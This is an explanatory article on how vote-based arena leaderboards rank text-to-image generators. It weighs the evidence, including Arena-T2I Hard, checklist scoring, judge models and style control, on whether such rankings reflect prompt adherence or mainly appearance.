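# Preference rankings and prompt adherence in image generators

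## How image generators are ranked by votes and what prompt adherence means

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. One common way to rank the dozens of competing generators is by popular vote. A public website, known as an arena, shows people two pictures made from the same prompt, asks which they prefer, and ranks the generators by these votes. Developers take the rankings seriously. For example, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) gives the new generator's rank in its title and again in its opening sentence.

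A table built this way records what people like. Whether it also records how well a generator carries out instructions is less obvious, and the doubt grows with the number of instructions. Take this invented prompt:

> A watercolour poster for a village bakery shows four round loaves and one blue jug on a wooden counter. A black cat with a white front paw sits to the left of the jug. A baker in a green apron stands behind the counter, holding up a tray. A clock on the back wall shows twenty past seven. The words TEN YEARS OF BREAD run across the top in white capitals. The scene is in early-morning light, with no other people.

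Counted one way, that is twenty separate requirements. One resulting picture might be lovely, with light like that in a good children's book and a baker with a believable face, but show five loaves, the cat on the wrong side of the jug, a clock at ten past ten and the headline TEN YEARS OF BRAED. Another might meet all twenty requirements but be dull to look at, with muddy washes and a stiff baker. A bakery with a printer waiting would choose the second picture, while somebody browsing for a mood would choose the first and might never count the loaves.

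People do type prompts like this. Arena, the company behind one of the best-known voting sites, analysed more than four million image prompts and published some examples. (Here, "Arena" means the company and its site, and "an arena" means any site of this kind.) One example describes a misty morning in a Danish village, down to the chipped blue paint on a bicycle, the rye bread in its basket, mud on a cat's fur and a cracked windowpane. It also specifies the camera, lens and shutter speed that the picture should imitate.

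### From a vote to a ranking

According to Arena's *How It Works*, a user enters a prompt, receives the outputs of two anonymous models and picks the one that "best fits your needs". The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking, and the site draws a new pair of models after each vote. Users can also compare two models they choose by name, but those votes don't affect the ranking.

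Arena builds its text-to-image leaderboard from users' votes. On its help page, it tells users to vote for whichever picture they prefer. It doesn't ask them to check the picture against the prompt line by line or to rate accuracy and beauty separately. Each vote is therefore a holistic judgement, which combines all the voter's considerations without recording how much each one counted.

Other arenas use slightly different ballots. *GenAI Arena*, built by Jiang, Ku and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, gives voters four options: left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad. The last option matters for adherence because it is the only way to record that neither picture was good enough. But the scoring method works with wins, losses and half-points, so it can't properly represent that vote. The final scores rank models relative to each other and don't measure whether the better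 of two pictures was any good.

That arithmetic began as Elo, the rating system of competitive chess. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that launched the original site for comparing chatbots, used the ordinary "online" version, which updates two ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

The actual result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the win probability implied by the old ratings, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. This method suits chess players, who improve and decline, but it fits AI models poorly because most stay fixed after release and the final ratings depend on the order of the games. In December 2023 LMSYS therefore switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. The scores are still called Elo ratings.

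The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a single number and assumes that the difference between two numbers fixes the odds between their owners:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

P(A beats B) is the probability that a voter prefers A's output to B's, R_A and R_B are the two models' scores, and the constant 400 sets the scale of the scores. If the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. If A leads by 400 points, the probability is 10/11, or about 91%.

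Nobody knows the scores in advance, so a computer searches for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. Write W_AB for the number of times that A beat B. The fit chooses the scores that maximise

L = Σ W_AB × log P(A beats B)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of models. With only two models this reduces to reading the score gap off the win rate. With many, it also fills in match-ups that never took place. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, each should win about 64% of the time against the next one down, and the model predicts that A would beat C about 76% of the time even if no voter has ever seen the two side by side. LMSYS handles a tie as half a win and half a loss.

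Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) report a snapshot of the Arena leaderboard in *Arena-T2I Hard*, a test of adherence on long prompts. In that snapshot, Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview-2k scores 1244 and Recraft's recraft-v4 scores 1109, a gap of 135 points. Dividing the gap by 400 gives 0.3375, ten to that power is about 2.18, and 2.18 / 3.18 is a little over 0.68. Voters should therefore prefer the Google model's picture about 68% of the time and the Recraft model's about 32%, even though the models are 26 places apart, at ranks 3 and 29.

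That conversion depends on the scale of 400 and the base of 10. The founding post specifies a logistic curve with base 10. The fitting code from Arena's own notebook, reproduced by bryanyzhu (2024) in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, defaults to a scale of 400, a base of 10 and a starting value of 1000. In a later technical post, Arena describes multiplying the coefficients of a standard sigmoid curve by 400 and adding 1000, and calls the change cosmetic. Read literally, that description uses e instead of 10 as the base, and a 135-point gap would mean a win rate of only 58%. But the same post explains that the rescaling is meant to match the range of chess ratings, and both chess and the published code use base 10, so 68% is very probably the right figure.

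The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the added 1,000 is arbitrary and scores from different arenas cannot be compared. For example, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst leads the art category on Arena with 1,422 in a table dated 29 November 2026, while a version of the same model at its maximum setting leads Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* with 1,195.

Because scores have error margins, Arena publishes a "rank spread" for each model, giving the best and worst ranks it could hold. The best is one plus the number of models whose confidence interval lies wholly above its own, and the worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (LMArena is the company's earlier name) listed 37 models with 3,846,390 votes on 16 December 2025. The leader, at 1264 ± 7, was alone in first place, while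 the model listed fifth, at 1157 ± 5, could have been anywhere from fourth to tenth. These margins reflect chance variation in who voted on what. They shrink as votes accumulate, regardless of what voters base their choices on, and would shrink just as fast if every voter judged by colour alone.

Bad prompts distort the scores in a different way, by narrowing the gaps between models. Arena found that about 15% of the text-to-image prompts it examined were not usable requests for a picture. People asked for a résumé in plain text, or for a video, or pasted in a joke about currency trading. When Arena removed these prompts and refitted the scores, strong models rose and weak ones fell. To see why, suppose one model wins 70% of contests on sensible prompts, which the formula converts to a lead of about 147 points. If 15% of all votes are in effect coin tosses, the recorded win rate drops to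 67% and the lead to about 123 points.

### Votes, arena scores, reward models and judge models

"Human preference" is a loose phrase in this field, and writers use it for at least four things that can go wrong independently.

A vote is one person's choice between two pictures for one prompt. If a bakery poster has a misspelt headline, the voter may miss the error, or may see it and not care. Only missing it is a mistake, because voters are asked which picture they prefer.

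An arena score summarises thousands of votes on a generator's images, cast by different people on different prompts. Random careless votes mostly average out, but a bias that voters share does not, and the fitted scores will reproduce it precisely. The score can also mislead when every vote was careful. If most prompts on the site make two or three demands, the score mostly describes how well a generator handles two or three demands, and a buyer whose prompts make twenty may learn little from it.

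A reward model is a neural network that learns from recorded human choices to give a single picture a score. Developers use reward models to train generators because they can score millions of pictures, which a crowd cannot do. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry formula too, but here the score applies to one picture for one prompt rather than to a generator as a whole. Two that recur in the literature are PickScore, trained on roughly 500,000 choices from a collection called Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv3, trained on about a million pairs whose annotations cover both looks and accuracy. Ban and colleagues attribute PickScore's weakness on detailed prompts partly to the open-ended preferences it learned from and partly to the underlying network's limited ability to represent how objects and attributes combine. The network can have this second limitation even if the people who supplied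 its training examples can easily tell a cat left of a jug from a cat right of it.

A judge model is a general-purpose vision-language model, a system that takes in pictures and text together, which a researcher instructs to say which of two images is better. It need not have been trained on arena votes. Jiang and colleagues tested several on their own voting data and found that the best, GPT-4o, matched the human choice only 49.19% of the time on average across image generation, image editing and video. The ballot had four options, so random guessing would have scored well below half. The figure is from 2024, and the models tested then are far behind current ones, but it still shows that a judge model's verdict can't be assumed to match a human vote without checking. Judge models can also answer yes/no questions about a single picture, and their accuracy at picking winners doesn't establish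 how well they do that.

Evidence that a reward model gives too little weight to spelling does not show that Arena voters do too, because they may never have contributed to its training data. A judge model that disagrees with voters might be wrong, or it might be checking whether the image has the right number of loaves while voters respond to the lighting.

### Adherence, appearance and the checklist score

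Adherence is the share of a prompt's stated requirements that the picture meets. Many papers call it faithfulness or prompt following. The lovely bakery poster misses four of twenty requirements, so its adherence is 0.80, while the dull one meets all twenty and has 1.00. Appearance is how attractive and well rendered the picture is, regardless of the prompt. Papers usually call this aesthetics.

Adherence and aesthetics partly overlap. "Watercolour" and "early-morning light" describe how the picture looks, but they count towards adherence because the prompt states them. The Danish village prompt also states that the photographic style should be "award-winning", but no one could confidently judge whether an image meets that requirement. Ban and colleagues deal with this by having a language model label each question it draws from a prompt as about either faithfulness or aesthetics, and they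 count only the faithfulness questions towards adherence.

A checklist score is an attempt to measure adherence, and it is simply the share of yes answers to a list of yes/no questions drawn from the prompt. Three questions from the bakery prompt are enough to show it working:

- Is there a cat?
- Is the cat black?
- Is the cat to the left of the jug?

The lovely poster gets yes, yes and no, for a score of 2/3. The dull one scores 3/3. A third picture might have no cat, but a black teapot to the left of the jug. A judge model that answers each question separately might apply the second and third questions to the teapot and answer yes to both, so this picture would also score 2/3. A dependency-aware checklist prevents this by failing any question whose precondition has failed. Without a cat, the second and third questions fail too, and the picture scores 0/3.

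Every question counts equally in this sum. On the full list of twenty, a misspelt headline lowers the bakery poster's total by the same amount as an extra loaf, although the baker would surely mind the misspelling more. Unlike a plain checklist, a voter can take that difference into account, but they may not notice either fault.

People who study these rankings disagree about their value. Critics argue that a high arena score mostly reflects how good the images look and is little evidence that a generator can follow a prompt with many requirements. Defenders reply that votes are the best measure available, because the person who wrote the prompt knows what they wanted and weighs errors by how much they matter. Advocates of checklists would check each image against the prompt's requirements one at a time and count how many it meets, so that an attractive image gets no credit for requirements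 it misses.

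## The case that vote rankings miss prompt adherence

The critics' main evidence comes from *Arena-T2I Hard*, a paper that Ban and colleagues published in June 2026. Six of the nine researchers give the company Arena as their affiliation, and two of those six, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica, are among its three founders, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Arena (AI platform)*. The six have no obvious motive to criticise their company's vote ranking, though they do have a new test to promote.

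Ban and colleagues argue that people increasingly use image generators for everyday creative work and ask for particular layouts, styles and lettering all at once, so a good picture has to satisfy dozens of constraints. A voter's single choice doesn't show which constraints a picture broke. Older adherence tests don't show much either, because their prompts are so simple that the leading systems pass nearly everything. The paper's abstract says that high arena rankings "fail to predict faithfulness" (adherence). The body calls arena rank a "weak proxy", which fits the results better.

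### A test made from the arena's longest prompts

Ban and colleagues started with prompts people typed into the text-to-image arena between January and March 2026. They removed unsafe material, personal information, duplicates, non-English prompts and anything that wasn't a usable request for a picture. A language model called the decomposer, in this case Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then split each prompt into yes/no questions. Finally, the researchers picked 310 prompts by hand, favouring those with the longest text and the most questions.

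The chosen prompts average about 430 words and 31 questions, and the most demanding prompt in the test produces 88 questions. Prompts in a random sample of 10,000 from the same pool average a quarter of that length and 18 questions.

Even ordinary prompts are more demanding than one might expect. The median prompt in the random sample produces 17 questions, and a quarter produce 25 or more, so the bakery poster with its twenty requirements would not be unusual on the site. But each question covers only a small detail, so even the researchers' example, a red cat sitting on a blue chair, produces five.

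The researchers chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the scores measure how well generators handle requests near the limit of what users ask, not how often they fail on typical ones.

### Eleven systems in two orders

The researchers ran eleven leading generators on the 310 prompts and had another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, answer the questions about each picture. The adherence column in the table below shows the share of yes answers. The next two columns show the systems' scores on two older tests, DPG-Bench and DSG, with the same judge model. "Arena rank" is the system's position on the full public leaderboard, and the last column ranks only these eleven by arena score.

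| System | Adherence, Arena-T2I Hard | DPG-Bench | DSG | Arena score | Arena rank | Arena order among the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-pro-image-preview-2k | 0.855 | 0.970 | 0.946 | 1244 ± 4 | 3 | 1 |
| grok-imagine-image-20260306 | 0.849 | 0.965 | 0.934 | 1170 ± 4 | 8 | 3 |
| gpt-image-1.5-high-fidelity | 0.796 | 0.970 | 0.942 | 1242 ± 4 | 4 | 2 |
| recraft-v4 | 0.787 | 0.956 | 0.914 | 1109 ± 5 | 29 | 10 |
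| wan2.6-t2i-v2 | 0.768 | 0.954 | 0.917 | 1132 ± 4 | 21 | 7 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-image | 0.768 | 0.954 | 0.921 | 1152 ± 3 | 14 | 4 |
| gpt-image-1 | 0.722 | 0.959 | 0.938 | 1115 ± 3 | 27 | 9 |
| imagen-4.0-ultra-generate-001 | 0.680 | 0.961 | 0.928 | 1148 ± 4 | 17 | 6 |
| imagen-4.0-generate-001 | 0.659 | 0.947 | 0.913 | 1130 ± 3 | 22 | 8 |
| hunyuan-image-3.0-fal | 0.609 | 0.947 | 0.837 | 1151 ± 3 | 15 | 5 |
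| ideogram-v3-quality | 0.523 | 0.894 | 0.855 | 1049 ± 4 | 42 | 11 |

The arena figures predate a change to the image leaderboard. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), from 26 October 2026 the leaderboard includes comparisons made in the site's Agent Mode.

Ban and colleagues stress two cases. Recraft-v4 is 29th in the arena but fourth on adherence, while hunyuan-image-3.0 is 15th in the arena and tenth on adherence. These ranks are not directly comparable because the arena ranks dozens of systems and the adherence test only eleven. Among those eleven, Recraft-v4 rises from tenth in the arena to fourth on adherence, and hunyuan-image-3.0 falls from fifth to tenth. The researchers also describe gemini-2.5-flash-image as dropping sharply, but among the eleven it falls only from fourth to sixth.

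The Recraft and Hunyuan results differ enough to matter to a buyer. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Hunyuan's 42-point lead in arena score means that voters should prefer its picture about 56% of the time. Yet on a prompt with 31 requirements, Recraft's model would meet about 24 and Hunyuan about 19, so a buyer who chose between them by arena score would get the model that misses about five more.

Systems with nearly equal arena scores can differ in prompt adherence. Gemini-2.5-flash-image, hunyuan-image-3.0 and imagen-4.0-ultra have arena scores of 1152, 1151 and 1148, with overlapping error margins, so these scores don't reliably distinguish them. Their adherence scores are 0.768, 0.609 and 0.680.

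The same three systems do lead both rankings, and ideogram-v3-quality is last in both. The arena ranking would have worked well for a reader who wanted only to avoid the worst of the eleven systems or to draw up a shortlist of three.

On DPG-Bench, whose prompts average about 70 words, these differences nearly disappear. Ten of the eleven systems score between 0.947 and 0.970, while the same ten range from 0.609 to 0.855 on Arena-T2I Hard. Recraft leads Hunyuan by less than one percentage point on DPG-Bench and by about 18 points on Arena-T2I Hard. DSG separates the systems slightly better. Hunyuan and Ideogram stand out as the two weakest, but the other nine all score between 0.913 and 0.946.

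Results on long prompts show that the leading generators still differ widely in how much of a prompt they carry out, so a buyer needs more than a ranking by looks. The older scores could support a defence of vote rankings, because if every good generator already followed its prompts, voters would have little but looks left to compare, and such a ranking would be enough.

The models differ most in adherence when prompts call for text in the picture. On the 21 prompts where more than 30% of the questions concern such text, adherence ranges from 0.471 for Hunyuan to 0.906 for gemini-3-pro-image-preview-2k. Gpt-image-1.5 scores 0.744, though it trails the Gemini model by only two arena points. The sample is small, but someone who needs text in an image, such as a bakery ordering a poster, would want to know about a gap that large.

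### What a single verdict leaves out

The critics' second argument doesn't depend on these eleven systems. A list of thirty yes/no questions has 2^30 possible sets of answers, a little over a billion, while a choice between two pictures has only two possible outcomes. Whatever a voter noticed about the thirty requirements, the vote records only which picture they chose, so nobody can tell from it which requirement failed.

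Even the best of the eleven systems, Gemini-3-pro-image-preview-2k, can miss many of the details in a prompt. One of the test's portrait prompts asks for a young woman with wavy, waist-length burgundy hair, two separate pupils in each eye, a tattoo with specified wording on her right collarbone, a silver cross in her left ear, and rings in her lip and nose. It also describes her clothes, her shoes, the background, the shape of the frame and the camera. The decomposer turned the prompt into 74 questions, and the model failed about 17 of them, including those on the double pupils, the exact words of the tattoo and the lip ring. On another prompt, for a city from the video game *Skyrim*, it failed about 10 of 67, including those on a ring of stone and a thumb intruding into the frame.

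Either picture might have won in the arena, and the vote would then have counted in the model's favour without recording the missing details. If the picture had lost, the developer could not have told whether the tattoo or the lighting was the reason.

Collecting more votes doesn't recover what each vote left out. Suppose, as a simplification, that a system's arena score R depends only on its adherence F and the look of its pictures L:

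R = a × F + b × L

Here a and b are the weights voters give to adherence (F) and looks (L). Millions of votes can fix the score R precisely, but many combinations of F and L produce the same R. Two systems with equal scores could be equally good at both, or one could make up for poor adherence with better looks. To find out which, somebody has to measure F or L separately.

Arena accepts part of this criticism. When it announced its category leaderboards, the company wrote that a single global ranking "no longer captures the full picture". For example, in its January 2026 figures, Qwen-image-2512 ranked 13th overall but sixth for portraits. However, category leaderboards use the same kind of vote, filtered by type of prompt, so they can show that a generator does badly on commercial designs but not whether it lost votes because of misspelt words or ugly colours.

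Ban and colleagues conclude that people "sometimes prioritize aesthetics over fine-grained prompt adherence". This is plausible, but their table alone can't establish it. The arena scores come from votes on all sorts of prompts, while the adherence scores come from 310 of the hardest. Hunyuan might follow ordinary prompts well and do badly only on very long ones. Voters could then have cared about adherence and still ranked it above Recraft. The table also has no separate measure of how attractive each system's pictures were.

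Two other studies offer some support for this conclusion. In one, *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), participants saw six pictures made from the same prompt and picked one to three of them. The instructions listed fidelity to the prompt, the logic of the scene and aesthetic preference as criteria. The researchers collected 1,848 votes and remarked that people tended to favour the most visually distinctive picture over the one that best matched the prompt.

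Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, examined how such a tendency could affect a ranking. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, which they described as AI-generated although half were real photographs. They used the answers to simulate a leaderboard with two competitors, one represented by the less attractive real faces and the other by the more attractive generated ones. The generated faces led by about 124 points, equivalent to winning about two contests in three. When the researchers matched more attractive photographs against less attractive generated faces, the photographs led by only about 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. The participants had no detailed prompt to check, so the study bears on realism and beauty rather than adherence, but it shows that a shared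 taste can change a ranking substantially. The 124-point lead is almost as large as the gap between gemini-3-pro-image-preview-2k and recraft-v4 in the real arena.

### The precedent from text generation

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had raised the same doubt about chatbots three years earlier. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), they asked what a person's overall rating of generated text captures. They separated overall judgements from detailed ones, which an arena vote can't do.

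One group of paid raters checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, answering yes or no for each. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by four language models and the rest by people. The errors included false statements, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request and "inconsistency", meaning that the text misrepresented or changed information in the request. A separate group rated each text overall from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

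The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the overall mark from the errors:

overall mark = base − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Each e records whether a kind of error is present, and each w is the number of marks deducted for it. The weights were fitted with Lasso, which shrinks them and sets the least useful ones to zero, leaving six kinds of error with a weight. Refusal had by far the largest weight, while false statements and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The four kinds with zero weight were also the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of texts, so their zeros don't show that raters wouldn't mind them.

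The overall scores reflected many kinds of error, but two very important kinds had little effect on them. Of the ten kinds, inconsistency is the most similar to poor prompt adherence in an image, because both mean departing from the request.

The raters who checked for errors using a list also gave an overall mark at the end, and their marks tracked the errors more closely than those of people who hadn't used the list. Having to look for faults changed people's overall judgment, and arena voters have no such list to work through.

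A second experiment tested whether style could hide errors. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with great confidence, then had paid raters check the results. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, as an estimate of the true rate. These are the shares of texts in which each group found an error, leaving out refusals:

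| Tone of the text | False statements: paid raters | False statements: researchers | Inconsistency: paid raters | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the tone grew more confident, the researchers found more errors and the paid raters found fewer, even though the raters had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. For false statements, the two groups ranked the three tones in opposite orders. Raters also gave higher overall marks to texts they found more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers note that this doesn't show that assertiveness raised the marks, since better texts may simply sound more confident.

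A polished image may hide a missed requirement much as a confident tone hides a false claim. The comparison is weaker for false statements, because a reader has to look up a wrong date, while a viewer can see an extra loaf in the picture. It is stronger for inconsistency, which a rater could find just by comparing the text with the request, as a voter could compare a poster with its prompt. Even so, when the models had no instruction about tone, the paid raters reported only a third as many of these errors as the researchers did.

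The study is a limited precedent. The researchers supplied the "true" error rates themselves and acknowledge that these are not strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023, and the people rating the texts hadn't written the requests. The second experiment is also evidence against giving untrained people checklists, since the raters who missed so many errors were answering yes/no questions. Hosking and colleagues still call human judgement necessary, and suggest that trained, well-motivated raters might avoid some of these problems.

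A more recent study of text found that another surface feature, length, was associated with people's choices. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares having people score text against a rubric with having them choose the better of two outputs. The higher-quality text in a pair was often also longer, so the researchers rewrote the weaker text in 300 pairs to reverse which was longer and asked annotators to choose again. They estimated that about 66% of the annotators' original advantage over chance in picking the better text was associated with length. Much of the annotators' apparent ability to recognize quality may therefore have been a preference for longer text.

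## The case that vote rankings are a sound measure

Even if voters favour long answers or attractive pictures, their votes may still rank models correctly. Suppose two image generators make equally attractive pictures, but one follows prompts better. The preference for attractive pictures then favours neither, and over thousands of votes even a slight preference for accuracy will put the more accurate one ahead. Text models are a good way to test this idea because researchers can check the ranking against an answer key.

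### Rankings by comparison can match rankings by accuracy

In *Correct Looks Better*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ranked language models in two ways on five standard tests. The first ranking used accuracy, the share of answers that matched the key. For the second, they removed the options from any multiple-choice questions, so that models had to write out their answers and could differ in style as well as correctness. A judge language model then compared two answers to the same question, without the key, and picked one. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices, much as Arena does with votes.

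The table shows how often the two rankings put a pair of models in opposite orders when the judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs.

| Test | Content | Models ranked | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | hard questions in many subjects | 12 | 6.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level problems | 10 | 8.9% |
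| GSM8K | school mathematics | 27 | 7.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | mixed reasoning tasks | 13 | 7.7% |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 11 | 20% |

The paper's abstract reports a Spearman correlation above 0.9 between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. That figure fits the first four tests, but the correlation for SimpleQA is clearly weaker.

SimpleQA is also where comparing answers helped most. The judge could answer only 4.9% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. When it marked answers right or wrong one at a time, its ranking disagreed with the accuracy ranking on 38.2% of pairs, nearly twice as many as when it compared answers. So a voter who couldn't reliably check thirty requirements might still pick the better picture more often than not. But comparing didn't help every judge. OpenAI's o3, which answers 59.3% of SimpleQA correctly, produced a better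 ranking by marking answers one at a time, and so did Google's much weaker gemma-3-27b-it. Averaged over all five tests, the two methods did about equally well with each of the three OpenAI judges.

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on some other basis. Yet a ranking built from those comparisons alone disagreed with the accuracy ranking on only 16% of pairs of models. Remeli and Hardt traced part of this agreement to "echo", a fault in which a model repeats itself or invents further questions after giving its final answer. To test its effect, they took 500 pairs of answers without echo and added repeated text to one answer at a time. The judge in this test, o3, originally chose answer A 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when echo was added to A and rose to 81% when it was added to B. When exactly one answer was correct,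 the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, but there were only 108 such pairs.

Echo improved the ranking because weak models do it more. On BIG-Bench Hard, the researchers detected it in 97.8% of answers from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B and in none from GPT-4o. Image generators may have similar faults. If the generators that draw mangled hands also tend to follow prompts badly, voters who judge by the hands will rank them correctly without checking the images against the prompt. This method fails when a generator draws well but follows prompts badly. That may be true of Hunyuan's model, which ranked fifth of eleven by votes but tenth on adherence in *Arena-T2I Hard*.

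The result may not carry over to images. No people voted in this study, and the judge chose the answer it was more confident was correct, whereas Arena voters choose the picture they prefer. The models also varied widely in ability, and ranking a tiny model below GPT-4o is easier than ordering the leading image generators, which is what a buyer needs. The researchers also dropped models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, although restoring them on GSM8K lowered the agreement only slightly.

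The biggest difference is that each of these questions has one right answer, while a detailed image prompt has many requirements, and a picture usually meets only some of them. The best system on *Arena-T2I Hard* met 85.5% of requirements. If it met each of 31 requirements independently with that probability, it would meet all 31 less than 1% of the time (0.855^31). Errors probably cluster, so the true share may be higher, but most votes on such prompts would still be between two flawed pictures. This resembles the comparisons in which both answers were wrong and the judge chose between them based on surface faults.

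Remeli and Hardt keep their claim within these limits. In their conference slides, they ask whether rankings from comparisons can reflect performance, and answer "In this verifiable setting, yes!" In the paper, they leave the question unresolved for open-ended tasks and don't test what happens when a developer trains a model specifically to win comparisons.

### Comparing pictures is steadier than scoring them

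Choosing between two pictures is easier than giving one picture a mark out of ten. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) explains why this is so for qualities that people perceive directly, such as image quality. People need careful training to use a scale in the same way, and even then one person's marks can drift from day to day. Comparisons avoid that problem, suit untrained participants, and generally detect smaller differences with less error.

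Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for judge models in *GenArena*. They used image pairs for which people had already chosen the better picture. A judge model either scored each picture separately or compared the two directly, and the researchers counted how often its verdict matched the human choice. The table gives the results for three small open judge models, on pictures made from text and on edits to existing pictures.

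| Judge model | Text-to-image, scored | Text-to-image, compared | Editing, scored | Editing, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 49.1% | 60.5% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| GLM 4.6V Flash | 48.2% | 54.7% | 68.3% | 87.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 50.7% | 61.9% | 53.4% | 75.0% |

Comparing helped in each of these cases, but much less for text-to-image generation than for editing. It lowered the score of another judge, UnifiedReward, from 75.0% to 73.3% on the same editing pairs. That judge had already been trained to predict preferences.

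Some of the gain comes from forcing a decision. When Qwen3-VL 8B scored the editing pictures separately from 0 to 10, it gave both pictures the same score in 23.5% of pairs, and the researchers counted each tie as a failure. Settling the ties by coin toss would have raised its accuracy from 58.3% to about 70%, nearly half the gain it got from comparing the pictures. Ties also lower accuracy when the judge compares pictures. On another set of editing pairs, it matched people's choices 83.9% of the time when it had to pick a winner, but only 54.9% when it could declare a tie. It called a tie in nearly 40% of the cases where people had seen a clear winner.

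Judge models were also more consistent when comparing than when scoring. Li and colleagues ran the same judge five times on the same material and measured its consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when every run gives the same verdict and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.73 for scoring and 0.86 for comparing on one collection, and 0.52 and 0.66 on another.

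The researchers then ranked seven image-editing systems by each method and checked both rankings against Arena's. The ranking from comparisons had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with Arena's, and the ranking from scores only 0.36. This gap may not be due to the method alone, because the comparisons came from Qwen3-VL 8B, while the scores came from GPT-4.1 and were mostly taken from other groups' papers. With only seven systems, a single one can also change the correlations a great deal. Leaving out OpenAI's GPT Image 1 raises them to 0.94 and 0.54.

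On a larger test with a bigger judge, agreement with Arena's ranking fell as the tasks grew more complicated. The correlation was 0.87 for basic edits, 0.80 for edits that need reasoning and 0.50 for pictures that combine several reference images. Li and colleagues attribute the 0.50 correlation to the simpler prompts in the arena. If they're right, a good arena ranking is weaker evidence of how well systems handle complicated requests, which is close to what the critics claim.

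*GenArena* makes a good case for asking judges to compare pictures instead of scoring them out of ten. But it uses human votes as the standard of correctness, so it can't show that votes reflect prompt adherence. It also doesn't test comparisons against yes/no questions. Judges don't need a shared scale to answer "Is the cat black?", so the usual objection to scoring applies much less to a checklist of such questions.

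### Repairs within the voting system

Defenders can also accept that votes have faults and try to correct them without giving up voting. The simplest correction is to divide the votes by subject. After grouping a large collection of image prompts by similarity, Arena introduced seven categories:

- product, branding and commercial design
- 3D imaging and modelling
- cartoon, anime and fantasy
- photorealistic and cinematic imagery
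- art
- portraits
- text rendering

The photorealistic category covers about 43% of prompts and the 3D category about 10%. A prompt can belong to several categories or none, so the bakery poster could count towards commercial design, art and text rendering. Each category has its own ranking, and the differences between rankings are useful. Flux-2-dev, for example, does well in the poster's three categories but poorly in portraits. On 30 July 2026 Arena added the same seven categories to its rankings for image editing.

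Developers use these rankings to see where a new version has improved. Microsoft AI reported that MAI-Image-2.6 gained 79 points over its predecessor overall and 91 in text rendering. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the new version should win about 61% of votes against the old one overall and 63% in text rendering. The extra gain in text rendering therefore amounts to only about two more votes in a hundred.

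None of the seven categories sorts prompts by how many requirements they contain. Arena's text leaderboard already had a "hard prompts" category in 2024, and Ban and colleagues have shown that a language model can count the requirements in an image prompt. A ranking based only on votes for long prompts would therefore be a small addition. It would address the complaint that most votes concern simpler requests, but not the one that voters overlook details.

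The second correction filters out about 15% of image prompts as noise, which widens the gaps between strong and weak models. Arena uses a language model to find these prompts. Many ask for something the site can't do, such as changes to a picture the user hasn't uploaded. Others never say what the picture should show. But the filter doesn't correct a bias that voters share on sensible prompts.

Style control, the third correction, aims at exactly that kind of bias. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it for chatbots, where voters seemed to reward long and heavily formatted answers. The method adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

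P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, before conversion to the usual arena scale. Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature of style: length, number of headings, number of bold passages or number of lists. Each γ is the weight of that feature, and the fit estimates it from the votes along with the models' strengths. If longer answers win more often than the models' strengths would predict, the length term takes the credit, and a model that owed its wins to length drops in the ranking.

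For a feature with value x_A in one answer and x_B in the other, the difference is

z = (x_A − x_B) / (x_A + x_B)

which LMSYS then normalises to put the features on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) give about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, even though both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

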